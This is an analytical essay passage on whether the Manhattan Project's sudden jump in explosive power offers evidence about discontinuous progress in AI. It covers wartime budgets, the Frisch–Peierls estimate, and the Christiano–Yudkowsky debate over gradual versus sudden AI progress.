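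Shah agreed that "totally new physics" would be a good reason to depart from the historical rate, but doubted that AI involved anything equivalent. Bensinger answered that he was not relying on unknown physics, because human beings already show what general intelligence can do. The equivalent in 1800 would have been a bomb that used processes like those in the Sun. Yet the Sun would have been a clue only to someone who knew that ordinary fire could not explain it. In the case of AI, Shah saw no reason to think that human brains work in a fundamentally different way from artificial neural networks. If they don't, developers could reach human ability by improving existing systems, without crossing a gap like the one between chemical and nuclear energy.

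## Whether the Manhattan Project's money caused the jump

When many investors compete, someone usually takes the small steps first, because even a slightly better product earns money. A government at war can pay for a large step all at once, without selling anything along the way. The United States paid for the bomb this way, so the bomb's suddenness might be due as much to how the government spent as to the energy in atomic nuclei. If the spending caused the jump, AI could jump wherever someone spends enough at once, but if the physics caused it, a jump in AI would require something like the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

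### What the project cost

For two years after Einstein's letter, the US government spent almost nothing on uranium research. Roosevelt's first advisory committee obtained $6,000 for experiments with graphite, and by November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects costing about $300,000 in total. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had spent $1.89 billion, more than six thousand times as much.

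In her February 2015 post on nuclear weapons, Grace gives the Manhattan Project's cost as a "nominal $19Bn", which is ten times too high. But she correctly puts it at roughly 1% of American GDP in 1943, which was about $200 billion, so she must have had $1.9 billion in mind.

That 1% compares several years of spending with one year of output. American output from 1942 to 1945 came to about $820 billion, and so the project took

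1.89 / 820 ≈ 0.23%

of it. American factories made about $180 billion worth of munitions during the war, roughly a hundred times what the bomb cost. The sum was still enormous for a weapon nobody had tested. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a 2023 essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the project, mentions more than 100,000 workers. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent 15,000 tons of silver for one of the uranium plants.

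*Atomic Audit* divides the cost like this:

| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design and assembly) | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $238 million | 13% |

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that made the fissile material for the bombs, and 4% went to the laboratory that designed them.

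Much of the Oak Ridge money paid for three ways of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. One plant, which cost $478 million, used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, turning the lighter atoms more sharply. Another, which cost $512 million, pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. The third, which cost $16 million, used the tendency of lighter molecules to drift towards the hot side of a heated liquid. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work. The engineers eventually used the plants in sequence, each one enriching the uranium further. Hanford's reactors offered another way to a bomb if all three had failed.

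*Reflections on making the atomic bomb* attributes most of the cost to this hurry. The project pursued every approach instead of choosing between them, and spent more money whenever that saved time. Other countries later built bombs, or came close to building them, for much less.

### The British, German and Soviet programmes

In the summer of 1941 Britain led the work on an atomic bomb. That July a British committee recommended a bomb project and estimated that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, or $20 million. Even at that price, Britain could hardly spare the engineers, and a plant there would have been within range of German bombers. In August 1943 Britain agreed to merge its work with the American project, and it did not test a bomb of its own until October 1952.

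Germany spent about 8 million Reichsmarks (roughly $2 million) on uranium research, about a thousandth of what the United States spent. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The physicists' last experimental pile, at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, never reached a self-sustaining reaction.

Stalin authorised a Soviet project in 1942 but kept it small during the war. The destruction of Hiroshima led him to increase its resources massively. Soviet spies had supplied details of the American work, including the implosion design. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* cites Rhodes's estimate that these details saved about two years.

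Soon after Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, scientists in all these countries, and in France and Japan, saw that a bomb might be possible. Only the United States paid for one during the war. The same money might not have given Germany a bomb in 1945. German leaders spent little partly because their advisers thought a bomb was years away, and those advisers had made technical mistakes that money alone would not have corrected. But nobody could have separated tens of kilograms of uranium-235 by 1945 on a research budget of $2 million.

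### Why the money and the jump came together

Grace explains the jump by physics, which leaves an awkward coincidence. Explosives barely improved for centuries, then improved by a factor of thousands when the United States spent a fortune on them, yet on her account the spending did not determine the size of the improvement. In the same post, Grace looked for a connection between the spending and the jump.

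The prospect of a jump may have attracted the money. If everyone can see that only a vast sum will buy any progress, they will save up and spend it all at once instead of spending a little every year. But the United States didn't save up first. It began to build the bomb more or less as soon as its leaders believed one was feasible, which suggested to Grace that nuclear weapons were already worth their price when people discovered them.

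The smallest amount available to buy may matter more. Grace compares the bomb to toothpaste. Someone who can only buy toothpaste by the bucket will probably buy a bucket and think it money well spent, but the bucket is a bad deal if the shop also sells tubes. If weak, cheap nuclear weapons had been possible, the government might have bought those. They were not, so it paid for powerful ones.

This explains part of the spending, but the minimum was more an amount of uranium than an amount of money. Little Boy needed 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. A plant with a tenth of the capacity could have produced that amount in ten times as long, so a smaller budget would have delayed the bomb rather than weakened it. In wartime, a bomb that arrived ten years later was worth very little.

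Grace also considered the effect of the war. War makes every weapon more valuable, so a new one is more likely to be worth building as soon as it becomes possible. But war also makes good weapons worth more compared with cheap ones. A government at war might have paid for the powerful bomb even if weak ones had been available, so the toothpaste argument may explain less of the jump.

Grace's last suggestion is that the bomb could have been built for far less, but the government spent the potential savings on speed. It could keep doing so until the bomb was only about as cost-effective as older weapons, which would explain why the first atomic bombs cost about as much as TNT for the same explosive power. Grace points out that enriching uranium by several methods accounted for around half the project's cost, and the three Oak Ridge plants did take about 53% of it.

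There is good evidence that the project was rushed, but nobody seems to have deliberately spent up to the point where the bombs would only break even with TNT. In December 1942 the project's leaders told Roosevelt to expect a total cost of about $400 million, just over a fifth of what was finally spent. If the early bombs were about as cost-effective as TNT, that was largely because the plants cost far more than anyone had planned.

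Grace admitted that all this was speculative and concluded that at least one real coincidence remained. Physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history, and it is hard to see how one could have caused the other. The war explains why the United States spent so much so quickly, but not why uranium contains so much energy.

### The missing bad prototype

In a later study from the same research group, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) gives the project a larger role in the jump and argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to carry a message of a few dozen words and failed within three weeks. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication.

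The reason is that inventors trying to do something for the first time sacrifice other goals to achieve it. The crew of the first non-stop transatlantic flight used a converted bomber, which needed range but no longer had to carry bombs. A crude device is also easier to build than a practical one, and its builders learn from it. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 while his competitors were trying designs that promised to be more useful but were much harder to make work.

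Korzekwa calls the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception he knows. The Manhattan Project needed a weapon that worked in the real world, and needed it quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials. Its scientists therefore solved many practical problems before they tested any device. He thinks that without those pressures the scientists would probably have taken the simpler course of making one or more experimental devices first, and that no army could have used these in war. On this view, physics alone does not explain why the bomb arrived so suddenly. He presents his four patterns as impressions from several years of research, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

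One critic objected that Little Boy was a crude prototype, heavy and inefficient with hardly any moving parts, yet was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb. A defender of Korzekwa's view replied that it contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which gave its builders a strong reason to get it right the first time. Lasers have at least as great a physical advantage over other light sources, but the first one did not have to be good because another attempt cost very little.

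The billion dollars is a fair estimate. Oak Ridge had cost nearly $1.2 billion by the end of 1945, and Little Boy used practically all the enriched uranium Oak Ridge had delivered by July. The comparison with the laser is also good, because it shows that a large advantage in physics doesn't always produce a useful first version.

The hydrogen bomb suggests what a more leisurely project might have built first. In November 1952 the United States exploded a device called Mike in the Pacific. It weighed about 74 tonnes, including the refrigeration plant that kept its fuel liquid, and no aircraft could have carried it. It fits Korzekwa's description of a first version that is useless as a weapon. But it yielded 10.4 million tons of TNT, and so its relative effectiveness factor was

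10,400,000 / 74 ≈ 140,000,

about thirty times Fat Man's. A device can be far too heavy to use and still set an enormous record for power per kilogram. An unhurried atomic project might likewise have begun with something that filled a building. Military usefulness would then have arrived in stages, while explosive power per kilogram would very probably have leapt at the first test.

### What a different budget would have changed

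The money the United States spent mainly affected when the bomb was built, bringing the date close to the earliest at which anyone could have built it. General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942, and the first test came less than three years later. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the project the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would then probably have built it at about the same time. The essay's general rule is that the cost of a given advance falls exponentially over time, so something impossible at any price in one decade becomes almost inevitable a few decades later.

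A twenty-year delay would barely have changed the size of the discontinuity. If the bomb had arrived in 1965 instead of 1945, the score of about 6,800 years would have been only twenty years lower, and chemists would hardly have raised the old record in the meantime.

Later nuclear programmes also give some evidence that the strength of the first bomb did not depend on American haste. If it had, we would expect at least one of the slower programmes to have started small deliberately. The first Soviet bomb yielded about 22 kilotons, the first British one about 25, the first French one (in 1960) about 70 and the first Chinese one (in 1964) about 22. These countries had very different budgets, and France and China were not fighting a world war, yet none of the four began with a weak bomb. They are not independent trials, since all of them knew that a bomb would work and the first Soviet one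 was a copy of Fat Man. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, but probably because the device fizzled.

Spending on ordinary explosives also offers a rough comparison. By Korzekwa's figures, the energy in a given mass of conventional explosive rose by only 20% in the century before 1945, even though two world wars gave governments strong reason to pay for better shells and bombs. Chemical explosives had little room for improvement, however much governments spent.

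So the project's money is why the jump happened in 1945 and in the United States, but it had little to do with the ratio of 2,400 between Fat Man and the best chemical explosive. For other technologies, money does determine the size of the jump. Korzekwa says that many record-breaking ships and buildings appeared mainly because someone had the means and the desire to build a large one with existing methods and materials. A shipowner who suddenly spends ten times as much can have a much bigger ship, which will break the trend.

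AI resembles ships more than explosives in that developers can usually make a model more capable by buying more computing power to train it. A government or company that suddenly spent a hundred times as much as anyone before it might produce a jump without any new physics or ideas. The pattern of spending therefore matters more for AI than it did for the bomb.

### Whether crowded fields can jump

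Christiano's case for gradual progress depends on that pattern. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that a giant jump is surprising when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, and that many people will usually be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. He thought both generalisations would hold for AI by the time it could transform the world. Heavy investment would already have produced the easy improvements, so nobody could leap far ahead by being the first to try.

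Yudkowsky answered that the money often goes to the wrong place. He compared the Wright brothers' aeroplane with all spending on machines for travel, and the first atomic pile and bomb with all military research. In both cases the broad field had many investors, but few of them were watching the area where the decisive work took place. He argued that the same might happen in AI, with somebody spending a billion dollars on the crucial method before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Total spending on AI would then be a poor measure of how many people were investing in that method.

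The budgets of 1939 to 1941 support his argument. Governments were spending billions on weapons, while the United States had committed about $300,000 to uranium research. Anyone who measured competition by total military spending would have overestimated how thoroughly the field had been explored.

His example also shows a problem with Christiano's rule, because its predictions depend on how broadly one defines a field. A reader of the exchange pointed out that heavier-than-air flight was arguably an uncrowded field when the Wright brothers entered it, but that flight in general, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. After any surprise, a gradualist can define the field narrowly enough to say that few people had been working in it. Another reader replied that averages behave this way, since the jumps in narrow fields cancel out when those fields are combined into a broad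 one, making its progress look smooth. The first reader agreed but added that a few inventions have far more effect than the rest. The bomb changed the world, even though it might count as a small jump when averaged over all branches of military technology.

The same reader thought Christiano might have cause and effect the wrong way round. People crowd into a field when it offers many small, profitable improvements. If the remaining improvements are few and large, only a handful of people can contribute and the field stays small. In that case, a crowd in AI today is evidence about the kind of progress people are making now, and a weaker reason to rule out a large step later. This seems right but incomplete, because money also changes what people find. Investors who have run out of small improvements in one area can afford to look in others.

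Christiano replied to arguments of this sort that a new method usually begins worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In an important field, people notice the new method and start investing before it overtakes the old one. He allowed an exception for technologies whose fixed cost is a significant percentage of GDP, if builders can't reduce that cost by accepting higher running costs. Such a technology may be far better than its predecessors from the moment it exists. The uranium plants nearly fit this description.

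He also thought it no coincidence that the bomb came from the country that spent most on weapons. He first said the United States practically outspent the rest of the world on them, then corrected this to about 35% of world spending on munitions, with the Manhattan Project making up a couple of per cent of that. American production figures suggest nearer 1%. He considered the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible, a case in which somebody could spend the equivalent of $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. That figure is high, since the project's $1.89 billion is worth less than $40 billion in today's money.

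His most useful concession was that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research and development went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Nobody would then have had the chance to try projects of intermediate size, so the first trillion-dollar project might leap past everything before it.

The Manhattan Project easily passed this test. American spending on uranium rose from about $300,000 in total to hundreds of millions of dollars a year within three years. By Christiano's rule, a jump in nuclear explosives should therefore not have been surprising. The physics also favored a jump, because of the energy gap and the critical mass. Either the spending or the physics alone would have led a gradualist to expect a jump, so we can't learn from the bomb whether a sudden increase in spending would have been enough without the physics.

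### Spending on AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and about $100 billion on developing computer hardware. He expected the total to reach trillions before AI took over its own development. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, partly because he expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from earning enough to justify that spending.

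Events have favoured Christiano on the amount of money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, reported by Fortune in October, total as much as $740 billion. That is over 2% of American GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad. The Manhattan Project spent about a tenth of that share of GDP in an average year.

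However, capital spending pays for buildings, power supplies and chips, and in Amazon's case warehouses, rather than for research itself. The companies use many of the chips to run existing models for customers instead of developing new ones. Their research budgets are much smaller. For 2024, Alphabet reported spending about $49 billion on research and development across all its products, and Meta about $44 billion. Christiano's trillion dollars referred to research and development, and spending on AI research alone is probably still well below that.

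Nor has the growth been as abrupt as in his example. Capital spending by the four companies is rising about 1.8-fold from 2025 to 2026. At that rate a tenfold increase takes

ln(10) / ln(1.8) ≈ 3.9 years,

during which several competing companies can try projects of every size in between. This is extraordinarily fast growth for an industry so large, but it leaves room for the intermediate steps that the wartime uranium programme skipped.

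The data centres also give Yudkowsky's argument some new support. In 1942 the government had the idea for the bomb but still needed three years to build the plants for it. AI companies are building data centres before anyone knows what their best use will be. Most AI methods run on much the same chips, so if a small team finds a much better method, its employer could give it a hundred times as much computing power within weeks by diverting it from other work. Yudkowsky described this sort of sequence in 2021, with a promising result followed by a sudden decision to scale it up. Heavy investment makes it less likely that such a method has gone unnoticed, but it also shortens the time between noticing the method and using it at full scale.

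### Proposals for a state AI project

Some people expect or want the US government to start a Manhattan Project for AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would start a project to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can) before the end of the decade. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for the same purpose. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it is meant to combine the national laboratories' data and supercomputers for scientific research.

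*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the Internet. A commenter objected that none of those industries depended on a single difficult step that a state could watch and control, whereas nuclear weapons depended on enriching uranium, and advanced AI similarly depends on very large clusters of chips. The commenter regarded the involvement of the military and intelligence services as inevitable. Aschenbrenner also expects discoveries that make training more efficient to become state secrets, because a method that halves the computing power required is worth as much as a second cluster.

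Chip clusters do resemble uranium plants, but in 1942 nobody else was building uranium plants. A state AI project would enter a field where private companies already spend so much that a budget on the Manhattan Project's scale would no longer be a leap. If the project cost the same share of one year's GDP as the whole Manhattan Project did, its budget would be about $300 billion, less than half of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

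A state could do more by combining what already exists. Suppose, for illustration, that it took over the computing power of five equally large companies and gave it all to one project. The largest project in the country would become five times larger overnight. At the current growth of capital spending, a single company would reach the same size in

ln(5) / ln(1.8) ≈ 2.7 years.

That would be a serious advantage over a rival, but it falls well short of the ten years that make a discontinuity substantial.

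Secrecy might matter more than money. Korzekwa warns that under the right conditions, such as a state effort costing billions of dollars, the first version of an important new AI capability may already be advanced enough to pose a major global risk. Private companies now spend far more than that, but they release intermediate models because they can sell them, and a state project would have less reason to do so. Christiano noted in 2021 that large private projects already produce a mild form of this effect when they work for a long time without publishing, because outsiders see a series of improvements as a single jump.

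## Whether the jump could have been foreseen

Christiano doesn't expect a sudden jump in AI without a specific reason, and he accepts that there was one for nuclear weapons. If physicists could have predicted the bomb's jump from theory, the lack of a similar theory for AI is evidence against a jump in AI. If they couldn't, Christiano's test would have given the wrong answer shortly before 1945, and the lack of a theory for AI shows little.

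The jump was partly foreseeable. By 1903, physicists knew roughly how much energy atoms contain, but nobody knew a practical way to release it quickly until 1939.

### Energy without a way to release it

In May 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, at McGill University in Montreal, estimated the energy in radium. Radium atoms break down by throwing out fast, heavy particles. The two men multiplied the energy of one particle by the number of atoms in a gram, allowed for the several stages of decay they knew about, and got at least 10⁸ calories. Forming a gram of water from hydrogen and oxygen, the most energetic chemical reaction they knew for its weight, releases about 4,000. The ratio is

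10⁸ / 4,000 = 25,000.

Rutherford and Soddy concluded in 1903 that, gram for gram, radioactive change releases at least twenty thousand times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. By modern figures, the full decay of radium releases just under a million times as much, and the fission of uranium about five million times.

Rutherford and Soddy also saw no reason why only radioactive elements should contain so much energy, since these elements behave like any others in chemical reactions. They thought all atoms probably did, and said this could explain how the Sun keeps shining. But they did not expect any known physical or chemical influence to change the rate of decay. They estimated that a gram of radium gave off about 15,000 calories a year, less than the heat from making four grams of water, and would keep giving off heat for thousands of years.

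People outside physics soon imagined what a faster release of atomic energy could do. Fraser (2020) describes how writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries imagined such weapons in fiction. H. G. Wells, who had read Soddy, put "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, but his bombs erupt for weeks, like radium decaying faster than normal. In *Harassing the Atom* (1921), a cable report in New Zealand's *Hawera & Normanby Star*, a Professor Richardson promises an "illimitable supply of power" if people could intensify and control atomic energy.

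In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. According to *Lord Rutherford's Work*, a newspaper report from that August, the reaction released a hundred times the energy of the bombarding particles, but Rutherford saw no immediate commercial value in it. He had good reason, because the gain applied only to protons that split a nucleus. At 250,000 volts about one in a billion did, so the beam returned about a ten-millionth of the energy put into it.

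Rutherford warned in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that hopes of getting power from transmuting atoms were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*. In another account, he limited the remark to the means and knowledge of the time, and he was right about proton beams. He did not doubt that atoms contained the energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as fearing that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

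The Nature report also predicted that the neutron, discovered the year before, would be a very powerful research tool. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and soon realised that an element which released two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

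Szilard did not know which element would work. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but misread the results. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously. Szilard failed to find a suitable element, and on 21 December 1938 he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. He had not yet heard that Hahn and Strassmann had found barium in their uranium a few days earlier.

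### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Even after the discovery of fission, most physicists doubted that a practical bomb was possible. Ordinary uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. The letter Einstein signed in August 1939 suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by ship. Frisch himself had dismissed the danger of a bomb in a review article.

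According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for critical mass a few months before, but without putting numbers into it. When the two men did so, they got a critical mass of about 600 grams, a sphere with a radius of 2.1 centimetres.

The American Nuclear Society gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, slightly below the 52 kilograms in some other sources. The estimate was therefore nearly eighty times too low. The error in the radius was much smaller, because mass grows with the cube of the radius. A 46-kilogram sphere has a radius of about 8.4 centimetres, four times the estimated radius, which accounts for a factor of 64 in the mass. The rest of the error comes from using too low a density for uranium.

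Frisch and Peierls's main mistake concerned the fission cross section, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron that could split it. They guessed 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), but the true value for fast neutrons is a little over 1. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that their choice was not unreasonable at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is more critical, noting that the number was twenty times the fission cross section known in 1940 and that they ignored scattering, which physicists knew to be large. Ignoring scattering partly offset the error in the cross section, since neutrons that bounce around inside the metal have more chances to split a nucleus. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite the bad estimate.

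Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, expected such a bomb to release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably to destroy the centre of a big city. Later figures show how far off they were:

| Source of the figure | Uranium-235 | Energy released |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | at least 0.6 kg | 1,000 tons of dynamite |
| British committee, July 1941 | about 11 kg | 1,800 tons of TNT |
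| Little Boy, August 1945 | about 51 kg | 15,000 tons of TNT |

Both forecasts put the amount of uranium too low and the explosion too small, but even the first predicted an enormous jump. A thousand tons of dynamite equals about 1,250 tons of TNT. If the bomb had weighed as much as Fat Man, its relative effectiveness factor would have been

1,250 / 4.6 ≈ 270,

which is about 150 times that of the best chemical explosive. On the trend AI Impacts used, this comes to more than four thousand years of progress. Two physicists had therefore foreseen a very large discontinuity more than five years before it happened.

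Their error may also have helped bring about the bomb, because producing 600 grams of uranium-235 seemed feasible for a country at war, and producing 46 kilograms might not have.

People who relied on experience with ordinary explosives did much worse. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to the American president, said in 1945, "as an expert in explosives", that the bomb would never go off. Scientists at Los Alamos bet on the yield of the first test, with guesses from zero to 45 kilotons. The test yielded about 22 kilotons. The physicist Isidor Rabi won with 18 kilotons, the only number left when he arrived.

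### What the absence of a theory is worth

In 1935 physicists could have given only part of the reason to expect a jump in explosives. They could have said how much energy was in the atomic nucleus and might have mentioned Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, but they could not have named a material that would work. By the spring of 1940 Frisch and Peierls could give nearly the whole argument, but only in a secret document, and the public had no reliable warning.

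Shah guessed correctly that the cause of the nuclear jump was visible in advance, though only a small group of physicists could see it, about five years ahead. Nobody has produced an equivalent of the memorandum for AI, which is some evidence against a jump within five years, though a company might have reasons to keep one secret.

How much notice depends on how often theory gives warning. Suppose that theory reveals half of all big jumps several years ahead, and wrongly predicts a jump in one out of ten fields that don't have one. If nobody can see a reason for a jump, the odds of one are multiplied by

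(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.56.

A 5% chance would fall to about 3%, or to about 0.6% if theory revealed nine jumps out of ten. These rates are invented, but they show that Christiano's test is powerful only if surprises are rare.

At least one of the ten large and robust jumps in Grace's survey surprised theorists. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that loses all electrical resistance at about 93 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record had been 23 kelvin until 1986, and many physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out anything much above 30. Trial and error can therefore produce a jump before anyone can explain it.

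### What someone in 1800 could have expected

Bensinger imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that totally new physics would lead to city-destroying bombs. He thought that without a theory of that physics, they might suspect that the first bomb would not also destroy the Earth, but they could not be confident. He argued that someone who gives a tiny probability to sudden, vastly superhuman AI because nothing so powerful has happened before would, in 1800, have had to be equally confident that the bomb would not destroy the Earth.

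Bensinger asked the same question about who would build the weapon. He thought the idea of a lone mad scientist building it sounds absurd mostly because a city-destroying weapon sounds absurd in the first place. Once the alien has confirmed that the weapon is real, he argued, a lone builder is only moderately less likely than a government. Nobody in 1800 knew the physics that made rare materials and huge factories necessary for the bomb. Bensinger wanted to show that it isn't crazy to expect general intelligence to come from a neglected area of AI research, unless one already has good reason to think that existing methods will lead there.

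Shah preferred to start with a historical rate and adjust it. If a random sentence generator produces the claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her house, we should give it less than a 10% chance. We should raise that a little if we learn that she loves Halloween, and a lot if we learn that she runs a haunted house every year. Shah saw "totally new physics" as a similar reason to raise the probability of a jump in the case of the bomb.

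Richard Ngo, an AI researcher in the same discussion, thought history could help even if bombs and AI have nothing in common, because people can learn from it how rarely progress depends on a great leap of insight and whether they usually exaggerate the difference between new technologies and old ones. Bensinger replied that people in 1800 would have learned more from even a little uncertain physics than from either fact.

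The practice of wartime physicists supports Bensinger's view of method. When Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he and his colleagues did not consult the history of explosives. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and concluded that it could not. This doesn't show that Shah's starting point was bad, because 5% would have been a reasonable guess without the calculation, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

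One commenter thought people in 1800 could have done better than either man allowed. Volcanoes, meteorites and natural concentrations of every kind of mineral had never set off a reaction that consumed the planet. So a bomb would probably have to combine materials in a way that didn't occur in nature, which would be expensive and would favour large organisations. Another reader answered that a universe in which any nuclear explosion ignites its surroundings would have looked the same in 1800. The argument therefore isn't a proof, but it was a good guess, since the Manhattan Project spent most of its money concentrating uranium-235 and making plutonium.

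### The Sun as evidence

*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives*, a dialogue apparently by Sammy Martin, is set in about 1870 and has a gradualist and a catastrophist discuss whether explosives will ever jump in power again. The gradualist says that the big step came with black powder, and that so many people are now improving explosives in so many ways that only small steps remain. The catastrophist points to the Sun as proof that a far greater source of energy exists. The gradualist replies that the Sun may be just a huge ball of gas, heated as gravity pulls it together, in which case people would have to pile up gas little by little to copy it.

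The catastrophist answers that Lord Kelvin has calculated how long gravity could keep the Sun shining, and that the Earth is much older than that. Some unknown energy source must therefore exist, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were only about as powerful as dynamite. The gradualist accepts the logic but doubts Kelvin's calculation.

We can redo the sums with modern values. The Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If it were entirely hydrogen and oxygen, at 16 megajoules a kilogram, it would burn out in about 2,600 years. The energy released by its contraction would last about 30 million years. Charles Darwin had estimated in 1859 that the erosion of one English valley took 300 million years. To shine that long, about 9.5 × 10¹⁵ seconds, the Sun would have needed at least

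(3.8 × 10²⁶ × 9.5 × 10¹⁵) / (2 × 10³⁰) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² joules per kilogram,

or more than 100,000 times as much as hydrogen and oxygen hold. Someone who trusted the geologists could thus have reached a figure in the range that Rutherford and Soddy later derived from radium.

The catastrophist's argument was available in 1870, but Kelvin, the best-known physicist of the time, drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years and that the geologists were wrong, though he allowed for unknown sources of heat. He wasn't easily persuaded of one either. *Atomic Transmutation* reports that in 1907 he had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and still did not accept that atoms change from one element into another.

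In the comparison with AI, the human brain corresponds to the Sun and present AI methods to ordinary explosives. Catastrophists think evolution happened to produce the core of general reasoning, which quickly took hominids from simple tasks to building spacecraft. Gradualists think brains became just good enough for knowledge to accumulate across generations, and that this accumulated culture explains the rest of the advance. The gradualist account resembles the theory that the Sun is only a very large pile of gas.

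The dialogue's author concedes a major difference. The catastrophist of 1870 could show that the Sun does not run on any known fuel, but nobody has a similar proof about the brain. Such a proof would have to show that known methods could not produce human abilities with any feasible amount of computing power and data. The author thinks the AI debate is in a worse position than the one in 1870, because it has no clear theory of what produces the brain's abilities and no direct evidence of a coming jump.

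Readers also objected that the author had picked an example that came true, and that a catastrophist could have argued just as confidently for personal jetpacks or routine trips to Mars. The Sun argument is better because it starts from something that already exists. But an example in nature only shows that something is possible, and the technology may still arrive gradually. People had known from birds for thousands of years that heavy things can fly, and the first aeroplanes were still feeble.

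The other objection was that the Sun releases its energy very slowly for its mass. It produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a resting human body produces more than one. Nobody could have inferred from the Sun or a gram of radium that a bomb was possible. Similarly, the brain proves that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but it doesn't show how many steps lie between present AI and something like the brain.

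### Physical limits instead of trend lines

Some people think forecasters should ignore the history of technology. One commenter in the debate advised looking at "streamlines, atomic mass spectra and the Landauer limit" instead of the Wright brothers, the Manhattan Project or Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip).

Atomic masses are the best case for this advice. By the late 1920s precise measurements showed that the heaviest nuclei are less tightly bound than medium-sized ones, so splitting them should release energy. A split uranium-235 nucleus loses about 0.09% of its mass, and by Einstein's formula each kilogram therefore yields

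0.0009 × (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules,

about twenty million times as much as TNT. Meitner used essentially this reasoning when she and Frisch worked out what Hahn and Strassmann had found. No graph of explosives from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene could have suggested such a number.

But a limit does not show how near the first working device will come to it. Fat Man's energy per kilogram was thousands of times below the limit for fission. Einstein's formula sets a much higher limit, about 20 billion times the energy of TNT per kilogram, which a bomb would reach only by turning all its mass into energy. Nobody has come close to making such a bomb. A forecaster in 1910 who relied on that limit would have correctly expected something enormous, but would have overestimated its size by a factor of millions and had no idea when it would arrive.

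For AI, the commenter suggests the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation. Even if an operation has to erase a thousand bits, the chip uses more than 200,000 times the minimum, so computers have a lot of room to become more efficient.

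That limit applies to computing, though, and the dispute is about ability. Einstein's formula gives the energy released by a loss of mass, but nobody has a formula that gives the ability to do science or outwit an opponent from an amount of computing power. The nearest equivalents are scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction errors to its size and the amount of data used to train it. Researchers obtain them by fitting curves to the results of earlier models, so they are trend lines of the kind the commenter wanted to avoid.

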